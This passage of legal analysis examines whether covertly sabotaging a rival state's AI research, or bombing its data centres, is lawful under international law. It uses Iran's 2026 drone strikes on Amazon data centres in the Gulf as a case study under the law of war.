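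Sabotage that does not amount to force may still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide. Corn and Jensen think this depends on what A intends, and that some carefully designed operations would break no rule. Secretly slowing B's research may not coerce B into anything. Telling B that the sabotage will continue until it halts the programme looks much more like coercion, but sabotage deters B only if B knows how to avoid it. France holds that a cyber operation with effects on its territory can violate its sovereignty even without coercion, while Britain denies that any such separate rule exists.

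If the sabotage did break a rule, A could not easily justify it as a countermeasure (an otherwise unlawful act in response to another state's breach), because AI research does not usually breach any rule, according to Corn and Jensen. Necessity requires no earlier wrong by B, and it might serve A better here than it does for bombing because the sabotage would not involve force. But if A fears that nobody will be able to control B's system, secretly making it less reliable could increase the danger.

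### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike soon afterwards damaged a third in Bahrain, perhaps because a drone landed nearby. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, this was the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centres. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and Amazon's services there had not fully recovered by 11 March.

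These attacks are not a precedent for preventive self-defence, because Iran was already at war after the American and Israeli attack of 28 February. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck the centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The stated reason was therefore the enemy's use of the centres at the time, not a more powerful system that somebody might build later.

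Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets aside whether Iran was entitled to use force against the Emirates and Bahrain, and considers only the *jus in bello*, the law governing conduct in war. Under that law, a party to a war may attack a data centre if its present or intended use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. UNIDIR found no public evidence that these centres were contributing to military operations. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) adds that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target's military use before striking, so Iran could not lawfully bomb the centres to find out how they were used.

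If A and B were already at war, A might lawfully bomb the data centre while the company was training a system for B's armed forces. A would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians. It could not justify attacking the building later just because B's army used a system the company had once trained there.
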